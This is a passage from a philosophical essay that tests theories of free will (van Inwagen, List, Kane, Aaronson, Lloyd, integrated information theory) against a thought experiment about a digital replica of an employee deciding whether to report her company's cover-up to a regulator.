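Anyone who accepts the two premises and Alpha can reject the argument only by rejecting Beta. Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to Beta in 1996. Suppose Ines has a coin that she could toss but doesn't. She has no choice about its not landing heads, since she couldn't have made it land heads, and the same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta then imply that she has no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But she does have a choice about that, because she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired the argument by giving N a stricter meaning, and few philosophers therefore think the counterexample settles the matter.

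To apply the argument to the replica, let P₀ be its state when the employer first runs it, together with its later inputs, and let L be its running rules. The employer has a choice about the state and inputs, because it decides when to scan Ines and what to show the replica, so N must mean only that the replica has no choice. With that change, the same steps show that the replica has no choice about what it does. Permission to rewrite its own code wouldn't give it one, because its state and rules would also determine what it rewrote.

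The replica's fixed program counts against parity if chance affects Ines's decisions but not the program's, though not if the whole world is deterministic, since her decisions would then be fixed too.

### Compatibilist replies

In *Thinking about Free Will*, van Inwagen cites a 2009 survey in which 59% of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, against about 14% for libertarianism. He warns that philosophers no longer use either word consistently.

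Earlier compatibilists, including G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer, held that someone could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she tried or chosen to. Engineers could test this on a replica that goes to the regulator. They would load a state that differs only in that the replica has decided to keep quiet, then check that it sends nothing. McCarthy imagined a similar test, cutting a wire and feeding in another signal. A replica can pass this kind of test even if it is deterministic.

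Christian List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, thinks this test for freedom is too easy to pass. Someone with a deep obsession may be incapable of even trying to do anything else, though she would succeed if she tried. An edited replica that could never even consider disclosure would pass in the same way, provided its outgoing messages still worked. List also adapts an argument from Keith Lehrer to show that "she can speak" and "she would speak if she tried" differ in meaning. Suppose that Ines doesn't try to speak, and that she can't speak unless she tries. It follows that she can't speak, but not that she would fail if she tried. Newer versions of the test appeal to a general ability that the person isn't using at the moment. List's counterexample is a pianist who can usually play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition.

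Other compatibilists reject step 4 or step 6. Van Inwagen illustrates the difficulty they face with an imagined prisoner, Alice, who lives in a deterministic world and will stay in her cell. If she is able to escape, she must be able to bring about a future in which she does. That future would have to break off from the actual past, follow a different past going back to the Big Bang, or obey different laws. He thinks she obviously can't bring about any of these.

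David Lewis answered this kind of argument in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981). He agreed that nobody can break a law of nature, but held that a person may still be able to do something such that, if she did it, a law would have been broken just beforehand. If the replica had kept quiet, some model neuron would have fired a moment earlier against the rules the program runs on, but keeping quiet would not have caused the misfire. Philosophers still dispute whether this is a real ability or a play on the word "able", and according to *No Easy Compatibilism*, many think that denying that the past and the laws are fixed gives up too much. In *Van Inwagen on Free Will*, Fischer criticized another of van Inwagen's formal arguments. He objected that the evidence for one of its premises supports weaker premises equally well, and that compatibilists can accept the weaker ones.

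In "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969), Frankfurt imagined someone who would force a man to act a certain way if the man were about to decide otherwise, but who never needs to step in. The man couldn't have done anything else, yet he acts for his own reasons and seems responsible. If Frankfurt is right, the consequence argument can be sound without threatening responsibility. List considers free will without the ability to do otherwise "watered-down". Still, the man acts for his own reasons, and so does a deterministic replica that weighs the company's conduct against its own loyalty.

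### A thousand runs from one saved state

A replica allows an experiment that nobody could perform on Ines. Suppose it finds papers less damning than those about the poisoned water. They describe a small leak, which the company has concealed but is repairing, and the replica is torn. The engineers save its state just before it decides and run it from there 1,000 times. With identical inputs, including any seed, it goes to the regulator every time. Then they feed fresh random bits into the model's synapses on each run, and it goes to the regulator 700 times and keeps quiet 300 times. (The numbers are invented.)

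If a replica is run 1,000 times from the same state and makes the same choice each time, the last 999 runs confirm only that the computer works. A compatibilist would expect this result from an agent whose reasons decide what it does. If the replica weighed the same reasons in the same state and did something else, she would think something had gone wrong.

Unlike in the first set of runs, the replica can really go either way in the second, but van Inwagen's rollback argument is meant to show that this is no gain. *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument* (Bernáth and Tőzsér, 2020) quotes his version, in which another Alice makes an undetermined choice between lying and telling the truth. God then returns the universe to its state one minute before the choice and lets it go forward again, a thousand times. She lies in only some of the replays, and the proportion settles towards some value. Van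 Inwagen thinks that after watching 726 replays, we couldn't avoid the impression that the 727th will be a matter of chance. But the 727th is no different from the first, and the first would have been the same if God had never replayed anything.

For the replica, the chance can be written down. If a run uses n random bits, there are 2ⁿ possible strings of bits, and the program turns each string into one decision. If D of those strings lead to the regulator, then

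probability of going to the regulator = D / 2ⁿ

With a probability of 0.7, a thousand runs will produce about 700 disclosures, and in roughly 95 out of 100 such experiments the total will be within 29 of that number. The replica's character affects D, so a more timid replica would have a smaller D. But once its character has set the odds, only the bits determine whether it discloses to the regulator in run 412, and the replica doesn't control the bits.

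Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, rejects the assumption that the proportion must settle. The law of large numbers guarantees this only for an event that already has a fixed probability, and whether a free act has one is the point in dispute. Alice might lie once, tell the truth 9 times, lie 90 times, tell the truth 900 times, and continue in this pattern, so that the proportion of lies would swing forever between about 1/11 and 10/11. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, likewise distinguishes a settled proportion from other possible results of a replay. This reply may work for Ines, but it can't work for the replica, because ordinary random bits have fixed odds. If human free choices have no fixed probability, adding random bits doesn't reproduce them, and the parity argument fails at that step. Buchak adds that nobody could test, even in principle, whether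 free choices have fixed probabilities.

Agent-causal libertarians answer differently. Bernáth and Tőzsér quote Timothy O'Connor, who says that he might have a probability of 0.8 of deciding to join his students at the pub and still be able to resist. For O'Connor, the probability predicts how often he would join them across many similar occasions, but he settles what happens on each one. If so, Ines and her replica could have the same odds, and no record of their behaviour would show that she settles her own choices while the bits determine the replica's. This version of libertarianism is the hardest to answer with the parity argument.

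Bernáth and Tőzsér raise a difficulty for agent-causal libertarians who think free choices have fixed probabilities. They argue that an agent who controls each outcome also controls the whole sequence, and therefore the proportion of each outcome. The probability then doesn't explain the proportion. A coin's odds explain why heads comes up about half the time only because nothing else controls the results. If this is right, agent-causal libertarians have to give up those fixed probabilities, as Buchak proposes.

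### Kane's torn decisions

Kane accepts that chance plays a part in self-forming actions but denies that this ruins them. His example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. According to Kane, she tries to do both at once, and each effort gets in the way of the other. He speculates that the conflict stirs up chaotic activity in her brain, which magnifies tiny quantum events until they affect which effort succeeds. Whichever one does, she has done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

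He compares this with a man who, in a quarrel, brings his arm down on a glass table to break it. If the glass breaks, the man can hardly say that chance broke it, even if the outcome was undetermined.

In the same way, the replica is trying to go to the regulator in the 700 runs where it does so, and trying to protect its colleagues in the 300 where it keeps quiet, so neither act is like a twitch. But it matters where the engineers put the noise. If they let the replica finish deliberating and then picked its action at random, chance would replace its decision. Noise in the synapses, where the two efforts compete, comes closer to what Kane describes. If that noise is undetermined, a libertarian of Kane's kind could accept that a replica makes such choices. But Kane also cares about how an agent came to have its character, and the replica did nothing to form the one it starts with.

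Critics reply that two runs of the replica can contain the same efforts, made for the same reasons and with the same strength, and still end differently, so nothing about the replica explains the difference. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, argues that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish undetermined choices from openly randomised outcomes. The replica is a hard case for libertarians because its undetermined choice is also openly randomised. Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, defends libertarianism, arguing that an agent who would choose differently on a replay need not have less control.

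Kane makes a good case that the replica acts on purpose in every run. He does less to show that it has some control over which purpose it acts on, and the replica with fresh random bits seems to have no more control over that than the deterministic one.

Even if Kane's account is right, few choices are of this kind. If the papers concerned only the padded expense claim, the replica might keep quiet in all 1,000 runs, with or without the noise. Van Inwagen holds that someone who sees clearly and decisively better reasons for one option can't take the other, so most choices aren't free. He thinks people can still be responsible for an unfree choice if it results from earlier free ones. A corrupt politician who can no longer refuse a bribe may still be responsible for taking it, because he freely made the choices that corrupted him as a young man. Van Inwagen calls free will "a mystery" because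 there are good arguments against combining it with either determinism or indeterminism (quoted in Hausmann, 2018, *Some Free Thinking about ‘Thinking about Free Will’*), but he doesn't conclude from his two arguments that nobody is free.

### Pseudo-random numbers and quantum numbers

The engineers could get their fresh bits from a formula, using a new seed for each run. Each run would then be determined, and the consequence argument would apply as before, with the seed included in P₀. They could instead use a device that measures a quantum event, such as whether a photon passes through a half-silvered mirror. On the standard interpretations of quantum mechanics, nothing beforehand determines the result, though some interpretations are deterministic.

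The replica couldn't feel whether its random numbers came from a physically random process or a seeded formula. If the formula were good enough, anyone comparing the two lists of results would probably find no difference either. A compatibilist has no reason to prefer one source, and neither does someone convinced by the rollback argument, which implies that neither source gives the replica control. The difference matters a great deal to Kane, because a seeded run could have ended in only one way.

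This has an odd result if one copy of the replica gets its bits from the formula, another gets them from the quantum device, and the bits happen to match. The copies have the same thoughts, feel torn in the same way and both go to the regulator, but only the copy with the quantum device could have made a self-forming choice. A libertarian can accept this, since an ability to do otherwise needn't show in what one actually does.

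A harder case is a replica that runs on Tuesday using random bits that engineers recorded from a quantum device on Monday. Nothing before Monday determined those bits, but they are fixed by the time the replica begins to deliberate. Kane places the indeterminism within the struggle to decide, so recorded bits presumably wouldn't satisfy him, and the engineers would have to connect the device directly while the replica deliberates. It is hard to believe that using a live connection instead of a recording could give a mind free will when it changes nothing about how the mind weighs its reasons.

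### List's two levels

List agrees with van Inwagen that free will requires a real possibility of doing otherwise, and with compatibilists that determinism doesn't rule out free will. He reconciles these views by distinguishing what is possible for a physical system from what is possible for an agent.

We describe an agent's state by what she believes, wants and is considering. LSE's *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2015), a short account of List's article, names two conditions that connect this description to the physical one. Supervenience means that the agent's state can't differ unless something physical differs. Multiple realisability means that many different physical states can amount to the same state of the agent. Describing only the agent's state therefore groups many exact physical states together, which philosophers call coarse-graining.

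With seeded random numbers, the torn replica fits the scheme neatly. The exact state of the machine includes the seed, while a description of the replica as an agent leaves it out. Three of the many possible exact states might develop as follows:

| The agent before | The machine before | The machine after | The agent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn over the leak | m₁ | m₄ | Goes to the regulator |
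| Torn over the leak | m₂ | m₅ | Goes to the regulator |
| Torn over the leak | m₃ | m₆ | Keeps quiet |

The machine is deterministic because each of its exact states has only one successor. But the state "torn over the leak" fits more than one exact state, and some lead the replica to go to the regulator while others lead it to stay silent. On List's account, an action is possible for an agent if at least one exact state that fits her present state as an agent leads to it. The replica can therefore do either, even without a quantum device. In the case of the expense claim, if every exact state that fits the replica's state as an agent leads to silence, it has no alternative.

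In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List makes what he calls an indispensability argument: we should take the agent's level at face value because our best theories of human behaviour are about beliefs, desires and options. He also allows that new science could undermine free will by forcing us to stop explaining behaviour in those terms. In line with this, List does not require an AI system's algorithms to be indeterministic in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025).

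The usual objection is that List's view talks past the traditional problem. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* makes this objection and contends that physical facts still bear on what an agent can do. Suppose an engineer looks inside the machine and finds it in state m₃. The description "torn over the leak" is compatible with going to the regulator only because it leaves out which state the machine is in. Similarly, someone who knows only that a face-down card comes from an ordinary pack can't rule out an ace, but if the card is a seven, it can't turn out to be an ace. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, argues that List still relies on a hypothetical kind of possibility, despite trying to avoid one. If so, the replica could have gone to the regulator only in the sense that it would have gone if the machine had been in m₁. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*,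 builds a probabilistic model from assumptions he thinks List must accept, and derives from it that physical determinism removes the agent's alternatives too.

List can answer that the objection mixes two levels, because m₃ is a state of a machine and choices exist only at the level of agents. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks physics has shown that people never have options. It is less convincing against van Inwagen, who asks whether this particular replica, in its actual state, could have spoken. The seed is not part of any description of what the replica believes or wants, yet a different seed would have sent it to the regulator, and the replica had no say in which seed it got.

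## Does it matter that a replica can be copied and predicted?

Engineers can run a replica a thousand times from the same moment only because they can save its state and copy it. An employer could use the same ability to predict what the replica will do. Before showing the replica the papers about the small leak, the employer could show them to a second copy overnight and know the replica's decision by morning. Even a compatibilist might find this disturbing. If the world is deterministic, Ines's decision may already be fixed too, but nobody has a record of what she will decide.

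In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) argues that prediction of this kind matters more than determinism. No discovery could disprove the claim that some hidden fact, or a book only God can read, already settles every event. He therefore asks how well a machine that obeys the laws of physics could predict a person without destroying them.

### Knightian freedom

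Aaronson finds two ideas in "free will": that nothing outside the chooser determines the choice, and that the chooser wills it. He leaves the second to philosophers, because a sceptic could always insist that God or the universe really made the decision. He turns the first into a test. A system has Knightian freedom if no outside observer, using any technology physics allows, could learn enough about it to give reliable probabilities for what it will do. The term is named after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in the 1920s about uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

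Ordinary randomness fails this test. Physicists can't say when a radioactive atom will decay, but they know the exact odds. Aaronson compares asking whether the last digit of the Dow Jones share index will be even three weeks from now with asking whether humans will contact an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years. Almost everyone would accept odds of one half for the share index, but reasonable people might never agree on odds for the aliens. Programmers meet the same difference. A bug that appears only when a random-number generator produces 3456 will seldom matter, but one that appears when a user types 3456 could matter every day, since the user may need that number.

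The torn replica therefore has no Knightian freedom, however good its random bits were, because an observer could state its odds.

Aaronson suspects that free will requires Knightian freedom, but he doesn't equate the two. He also doesn't see every successful guess as a threat. He once wrote a program that used simple patterns to guess the next key people would press when asked to type G and H in any order, and it was right about 70% of the time. He expects that people's sense of freedom would stay mostly intact if a machine could predict what they ate for dinner but kept missing the decisions that changed their lives. He is troubled, though, by the prospect of predicting people as well as astronomers predict comets.

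### A perfect predictor is a second copy

Aaronson cares about perfect prediction mainly because he can find no operational difference between a perfect predictor of a person and a second copy of her. Suppose a machine responds to every situation exactly as Ines would. Nothing anyone asks it or shows it will reveal that it is only a model of Ines and not another Ines. So if perfect prediction is possible, duplication is too, which raises some awkward questions. Ines could leave a backup before climbing a dangerous mountain. She could travel to Mars as data, and then someone would have to decide what to do with the Ines still on Earth. Aaronson treats these puzzles only as a reason to find out whether minds can be copied, not as evidence that they can't.

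The employer's replica is a predictor of this kind. The employer used it to discover that Ines would go to the regulator. If the replica is faithful enough to predict her perfectly, she has no Knightian freedom either. But Aaronson allows that engineers might build a less exact digital "mockup" that fooled a person's closest friends and relatives for decades before its behaviour drifted away from hers. Ines could then have a freedom that her mockup lacked. This may be the more realistic case, since any real emulation will be approximate.

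Aaronson also writes that even a program able to pass for human in conversation would go back to looking "crude and automaton-like" if people could read, trace and copy its code. He makes this remark while discussing whether deleting an emulated brain would be murder. He thinks killing is wrong because something irreplaceable is lost, so he would prosecute the deletion of the last copy as murder but compares deleting one of several to damaging property. By his own standard, the comparison holds only while the copies match, since two that have lived apart for a year each have memories the other lacks.

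Being able to read a mind lets people check whether it is an automaton, but doesn't make it one. A chat program that matches keywords looks crude on inspection because it has no reasons. The emulator's code contains only the rules for running the emulation, but anyone who traced a single decision would find an enormous number of neurons firing. They could make sense of the firing only by grouping it into Ines's reasons, such as a memory of a cover-up or a fear of losing a job.

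### Strong and weak compatibilism

Aaronson uses "compatibilism" broadly, for the view that free will can exist in a universe that runs on impersonal laws, deterministic or not. Weak compatibilism claims only this. Strong compatibilism adds that a person can have free will even if someone actually builds a machine that predicts all her choices, or their exact odds, and she can check the predictions afterwards. He accepts the weak view and rejects the strong one.

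A defender of the digital replica needs the strong claim, because another computer with the same file and the same inputs can predict what the replica will do. Passwords might keep people from making that prediction, but Aaronson is asking whether physics permits it. If the replica uses random bits, the other computer can still calculate the exact odds of each choice.

Aaronson's case against strong compatibilism is weaker than his case for taking copying seriously. He asks why we wouldn't admit that we fully understood a person if a machine could predict everything she did. But understanding how she decides doesn't obviously show that she doesn't decide. The puzzles about Mars and backups concern which copy a person should expect to be, and they don't show that any copy lacks control. Aaronson acknowledges that many people would call a predicted action free as long as the person herself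 chose it.

### No-cloning and the freebit conjecture

Aaronson asks what in physics would prevent human beings from being copied. Poor scanners aren't a sufficient explanation, because someone may build better ones. The only obstacle he can find is the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics.

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, so anyone can read it and write it down elsewhere. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two:

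α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

The numbers α and β set the odds of finding 0 or 1. A measurement gives just one of those answers and wipes out the remaining information about α and β, so measuring a qubit is no way to copy it. According to the theorem, nothing else works either. Imagine a machine that turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum processes are linear, which means that a combination of inputs produces the same combination of outputs. The machine would therefore turn the qubit into

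α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

But two separate copies of the qubit would be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

These can match only if α or β is zero, in which case the qubit was an ordinary bit. Someone who knows how a qubit was prepared can prepare another, but she can't learn how it was prepared by measuring it. Physicists can move an unknown quantum state from one place to another by quantum teleportation, but this destroys the original. If Ines's choices depended on such states, a technician might be able to move her to Mars but could not also leave her on Earth.

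The theorem alone doesn't give her Knightian freedom. An atom's quantum state may be impossible to clone, but once physicists know how it was prepared, they can calculate the odds of anything it might do. Aaronson needs qubits whose states no observer could ever learn, even as probabilities, which he calls "freebits". They would have to come from the beginning of the universe, because no known law fixes its initial state.

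He imagines a fragment of that state, perhaps carried by a photon, reaching a brain undisturbed. It shifts a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the pores that control whether a neuron fires. A neuron that would have stayed silent fires, others follow, and the person decides differently. For this to happen, the brain would have to be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in it can grow into large ones.

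Light from a laser couldn't carry a freebit, since a predictor could inspect the laser beforehand and work out the odds. Aaronson calls any such inspectable cause a "past macroscopic determinant", and a freebit must not have one. He considers the cosmic microwave background, radiation that has been travelling since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, as a possible source of freebits, but sees two problems. The hot early universe that released the radiation might count as an inspectable cause. And a person deep in a mine, where the radiation doesn't reach, would presumably have no Knightian freedom while she was there.

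It is also unclear why a photon from the early universe would make a decision Ines's own. Aaronson borrows an idea from the philosopher Carl Hoefer. The basic equations of physics work equally well in either direction of time, so one might say that her decision settles what the photon's state was, rather than the reverse. This denies van Inwagen's premise that nobody has a choice about the remote past, but only for microscopic facts that have left no trace. Whether a dinosaur kicked a particular stone is still beyond anyone's control. To avoid time-travel paradoxes, Aaronson also stipulates that a microscopic fact settled by a later decision cannot cause anything else.

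This is consistent, as he claims, but the choice is hers almost entirely because of the backward explanation. Without it, a freebit decides between her motives just as a random bit would, except that nobody can state the odds. Aaronson calls freebits one ingredient of the mind among many, no more a person's essence than the coating that speeds signals along the nerves.

He thinks the best feature of the conjecture is that evidence could refute it. It would fail if psychologists learned to predict people as reliably as astronomers predict comets, or if physicists found a simple description of the universe's first state. It would also fail if microscopic events took too long to affect a decision, though he would accept a delay of ten seconds, but not a year. The events must have no other large effects, because a predictor could measure those without disturbing the brain. And if every relevant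 quantum state could be traced to something like the laser, there would be no freebits.

Brain emulation assumes the opposite: that the brain has what Aaronson calls a "clean digital abstraction layer", a set of larger-scale features that contain everything relevant to thought and memory, with quantum events adding only ordinary noise. Aaronson considers the question open. He says he remains sceptical of the freebit picture, and that it is legitimate to suppose nothing in principle prevents perfect copying. His 2024 essay, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, returns to the contrast between AI systems, which people can back up, rewind and run again, and human beings, with whom nobody knows how to do this.

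### The weather and the gerbil

The weather is also chaotic, and nobody thinks it has free will. Aaronson replies that the weather is probably unpredictable only in the ordinary sense that we can calculate the odds of an outcome but not the outcome itself. Suppose a supercomputer, using the best atmospheric measurements quantum mechanics allows, calculates a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. One more butterfly might determine whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23%, which already averages over the effects of millions of other butterflies. A brain may be different, because a tiny push to a neuron that is about to fire could change the odds of a whole decision. A bad decision can also change the rest of a person's life, whereas a butterfly almost certainly can't change how often it storms.

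He takes another objection more seriously. Suppose a computer runs a deterministic AI that converses as well as a human being, and a gerbil sits in a box across the room. Sensors record the gerbil's movements, and the AI uses the record to break ties when it can't decide. If the odds of those movements can't be known, the AI has Knightian freedom but would lose it if someone unplugged the sensors. The objection is that a gerbil shouldn't determine whether the AI is free.

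Aaronson answers that the gerbil is best seen as part of the AI's surroundings. Someone could replace it with another gerbil or a random-number generator, and the AI would still run the same program. In a brain, the source of unpredictability and the processes that produce thought may be too entangled to separate without destroying the mind, though he admits only neuroscience can show whether they are.

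This explains why a gerbil wouldn't help Ines's replica. Engineers know where noise enters a digital model and can always swap its source, so Aaronson would count any source they added as another gerbil. It is less clear why noise that can't be removed should do more for freedom. If surgeons found that all the unpredictability in Ines's brain came from one small clump of cells that they could replace, it would be odd to conclude that she had never made a choice, because the discovery wouldn't change her reasons or how she had weighed them.

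### Prediction through one's own reasons

A defender of strong compatibilism can start from Aaronson's own premise that a perfect predictor of Ines would be a second Ines. If that is right, nobody can foresee her decision unless some Ines makes it.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, develop a similar idea with the story of John, a cook who knows how to make thousands of breakfasts. One morning he thinks of his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists scanned him and his flat and locked the scan in a safe with a computer that simulates both. The computer predicts the same omelette. Krumm and Müller argue that it matters to John's freedom whether the simulation had to include something corresponding to his thoughts about his wife, but not whether it finished before breakfast or after.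 If it had to include this, and if John is identified with the pattern of his thoughts and feelings, then he was the source of the decision in the safe as well as the one in the kitchen.

They conjecture that a computer able to reproduce the results of any program must, for most programs, go through the program's own steps. They haven't proved this, and even stating it precisely is hard. For example, they describe a computer that encrypts most of the simulation as it runs, so that the original's steps are all present but no simple procedure can find them. The conjecture hardly matters for the digital replica, because the employer's predictor is an actual copy. The employer learns the outcome only because the overnight copy reads about the leak and weighs the company's conduct against its loyalty.

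Krumm and Müller think John would have reason to worry if the computer had predicted the omelette in some unrelated way. Even this may concede too much. A colleague who knows Ines is honest can predict that she won't steal from the petty cash without simulating her, and his prediction succeeds because of her character. She should worry if someone could predict her decision about the papers from the temperature of the room, whatever the papers contained, since her reasons would then have no effect on her decision.

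Being the source of a decision in this sense isn't enough for autonomy. A copy of the edited replica would predict the replica's silence perfectly by going through the same process, but that process includes a ban that somebody else wrote.

### Foreseeing one's own decision, and defying a prediction

The replica itself may be unable to know in advance what it will decide. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, shows that no general method can always foresee decisions as fast as deciders make them. Suppose such a method existed. Number all the deciders that answer yes-or-no questions within some time limit, counting silence as a no, and number the questions too. Let f(d, k) be the method's prediction of decider d's answer to question k. If the method never exceeds the time limit, someone could use it to build a contrary decider g:

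g(k) = NOT f(k, k)

This decider works within the limit, so it has its own number, which we can also call g. If we give it question g, its answer must be f(g, g) because the method is always right, but it is built to give the opposite answer. This contradiction means any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider does. Lloyd uses a similar argument to show that, without a time limit, no method can always tell whether a decider will reach a decision at all.

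A decider that can reason about itself generally has to work through a decision to learn how it will turn out. Lloyd thinks this explains why deciders feel free, whether or not they are. He doesn't require the decider to be conscious, and he thinks a smartphone's operating system could meet the conditions for regarding itself as free, while a thermostat could not.

Lloyd's result does little to stop an employer from predicting its replica. It rules out a method that is always fast enough, but many particular decisions are still easy to foresee. Lloyd's wife, for example, always knew he would order the same half plate of chile rellenos at a restaurant in Santa Fe, even though he studied the menu at length and felt that anything was possible. Aaronson adds that an outsider needs only a little more computing power than the person she is predicting.

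The replica seems better placed if someone tells it the prediction. On hearing that it will go to the regulator, it can keep quiet out of spite. But the announcement is a new input, which the employer has to include in its calculation. Let r(m) be what the replica does when told m. An announcement comes true only if

r(m) = m

A spiteful replica always does the opposite of what it is told it will do, so no prediction announced to it can be true. If a replica is determined to expose the leak whatever anyone tells it, the only prediction that can be true is that it will expose the leak. The employer can still work out what either replica would do after each announcement, and could follow Aaronson's suggestion of sealing the real prediction in an envelope until the replica has acted.

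Defiance is therefore poor evidence of freedom. An engineer could wire a lamp to switch off whenever a sensor receives the prediction "on", and on when it receives "off". The lamp would make every announced prediction false without making any choices. The resolute replica makes itself easy to predict because it has a good reason and sticks to it.

### A thousand replicas, one decision

Suppose the employer runs a thousand identical, deterministic replicas and shows them all the papers about the poisoned water at the same moment. All of them write to the regulator. None gives the others orders or knows what they are doing, and each writes because of its own deliberation. There seem to have been a thousand choices, all with the same content.

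A replica that knows its situation has to make those choices as if it were deciding for all the replicas. One of a thousand ordinary employees might keep quiet because someone else will surely report the company. But if a replica leaves the job to the others, they will all leave it too.

Newcomb's problem raises the same issue with a single copy. A predictor offers someone two closed boxes, and she may take the first alone or both. The second always contains $1,000. The first contains $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that she would take only that one, and nothing if it foresaw that she would take both. The money is already in place, so taking both seems to gain her $1,000 whatever the predictor foresaw, yet people who take only the first box leave much richer. Aaronson would take only the first. He argues that a person could base her choice on anything, even the number of letters in a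 childhood friend's name, so a reliable predictor must contain a full copy of her. As she deliberates, she can't rule out that she is the copy, and if she is, her choice is an ordinary cause of the first box being filled. Those who take both boxes reply that this changes the problem, because a person who knows she isn't the copy can't affect what the box contains.

Someone in this position also faces a separate puzzle about what to expect next. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) proposes a theory in which the chances of an observer's next experience depend only on the observer's present state, and uses scanned and simulated people as one of its test cases. But the replica can decide what to do about the papers without knowing which copy it is.

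Its practical position is worse than its philosophical one. Suppose the employer tests a copy with the papers about the poisoned water, and gives the same papers to the working replica only if the copy keeps quiet. If the replica is the kind that discloses, the copy will disclose and the working replica will never see the papers. If it is the kind that keeps quiet, it will see them and keep quiet. The employer is safe either way and hasn't edited anything. A replica that used fresh random bits to disclose with probability p would get the news out with probability

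(1 − p) × p

which is never more than one quarter. Randomness gave the torn replica no extra control over its choice, but here it gives a replica its only chance of being heard. The employer could also try a thousand wordings of the papers on a thousand copies, keep the one that led to silence, and show that version to the working replica. If the replica is faithful enough, both methods would work on Ines too.

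## Would a replica really choose, or only simulate choosing?

The employer can predict what its replica will do by running a copy overnight, because the copy goes through the same deliberation. A critic might accept this and still deny that either the copy or the replica decides anything. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle pointed out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, so a simulation of choosing may or may not be real choosing.

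Someone who calls the replica an artefact, and not a duplicate of Ines's mind, could mean that it doesn't really choose, just as a wax apple isn't really an apple. She could also mean only that somebody manufactured it. Being manufactured doesn't show that the replica's choices are imitations, since apples grown purely for profit are still apples. Manufacture might count against its autonomy for other reasons, such as its makers' purposes or its missing past. But to show that the replica only imitates choosing, a critic has to find something that choosing requires and the replica lacks.

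### Integrated information

According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, a replica on an ordinary computer isn't conscious. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) apply the theory to free will in *Only what exists can cause* and hold that nobody can have free will without being conscious. Their argument therefore reopens the question of whether the replica is sentient.

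The theory starts from experience, not from the brain. Tononi and colleagues list five features that they think every experience has: it exists for the one who has it, it is this particular experience, it is a single whole, it has definite limits, and it has a structure. They then ask what a physical system must be like to have the same features. They hold that to exist physically is to affect things and be affected by them, so they restate each feature in terms of causes and effects. For example, a system that exists for itself must affect itself and not just its surroundings.

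Wholeness is the feature that causes trouble for computers. To measure it, researchers would begin with a table giving, for every state the system could be in, the probability of each state that could follow. From this they would work out how much the system's present state fixes about its own previous and next states. Then they would cut the system in two on paper, replace whatever passes across the cut with noise, and see how much of this is lost. In outline, the integrated information, written φ, is

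φ = the loss from whichever cut does the least damage

Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. If both are on now, both were on a moment ago and both will be on next. Cutting either link loses some of this information, so φ is above zero. If each switch copies only itself, a cut between them loses nothing, so φ is zero. φ is also zero if the first switch controls the second but the second does not affect the first, because cutting the connection from the second to the first loses nothing.

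A brain contains many overlapping groups of neurons with some φ. According to the theory, only the group with the highest φ of these overlapping groups is a real entity. The theory identifies an experience with the whole structure of causes and effects inside that group. A second quantity, Φ, adds up that structure and measures how much consciousness there is.

Tononi and colleagues expect to find the winning group mostly towards the back of the cortex, where neurons form densely linked grids. They point out that the cerebellum has many more neurons than the cortex, yet people can lose it without any direct loss of consciousness. According to the theory, this is because the cerebellum is divided into separate modules with largely one-way wiring. They also cite studies in which causal interactions within the cortex broke down when people lost consciousness.

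### Four freedoms

Ines's neurons do what their inputs make them do, which seems to leave her no part in her decision. Tononi and colleagues reply that those neurons don't exist in their own right while she is conscious. Only one entity can exist in its own right in a given group of neurons, they argue, and while Ines deliberates, that entity is her experience. They add that only what exists in its own right can cause anything. Her reasons are part of her experience, so on their view her reasons, not her neurons, caused her decision.

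This account doesn't require her choice to be undetermined. Ines must be aware of alternatives, even if only one of them is physically possible. Tononi and colleagues think that a detailed model of someone's neurons might one day predict which charity that person will give to, and that the choice would still be free. They illustrate the difference between predicting and causing with two identical rows of dominoes that start to topple at the same time. When a domino falls in one row, we can predict that the next one will fall in both rows, but the falling domino knocks over only the next one in its own row.

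They would therefore say that the employer's overnight copy forecasts a decision without making one. Krumm and Müller thought that John, their cook, was the source of his breakfast decision both in the kitchen and in the locked safe, but on integrated information theory there was no conscious subject in the safe.

Tononi and colleagues require four freedoms in addition to consciousness:

| Freedom | What it requires | How someone can lack it |
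|---|---|---|
| Imagination | Seeing more than one course of action | A driver on an empty road listens to music and never thinks of turning off |
| Evaluation | Weighing reasons for the alternatives | A thoroughly indoctrinated person picks the "right" option automatically |
| Decision | Deciding and intending an action oneself | Someone uses a magnetic field to make a voter's decision-making neurons fire |
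| Execution | Controlling the action that follows | A drinker resolves to stop, but an overwhelming urge defeats the resolution |

Ines has all four when she reads about the poisoned water. She thinks of going to the regulator and of keeping quiet, weighs the town against her colleagues, decides, and sends the papers. A faithful replica seems to go through the same stages, and nothing in the table mentions neurons. But Tononi and colleagues count alternatives and reasons as real only when they are part of a conscious experience, so they would say an unconscious replica has no real alternatives or reasons.

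### Four gates and 117 gates

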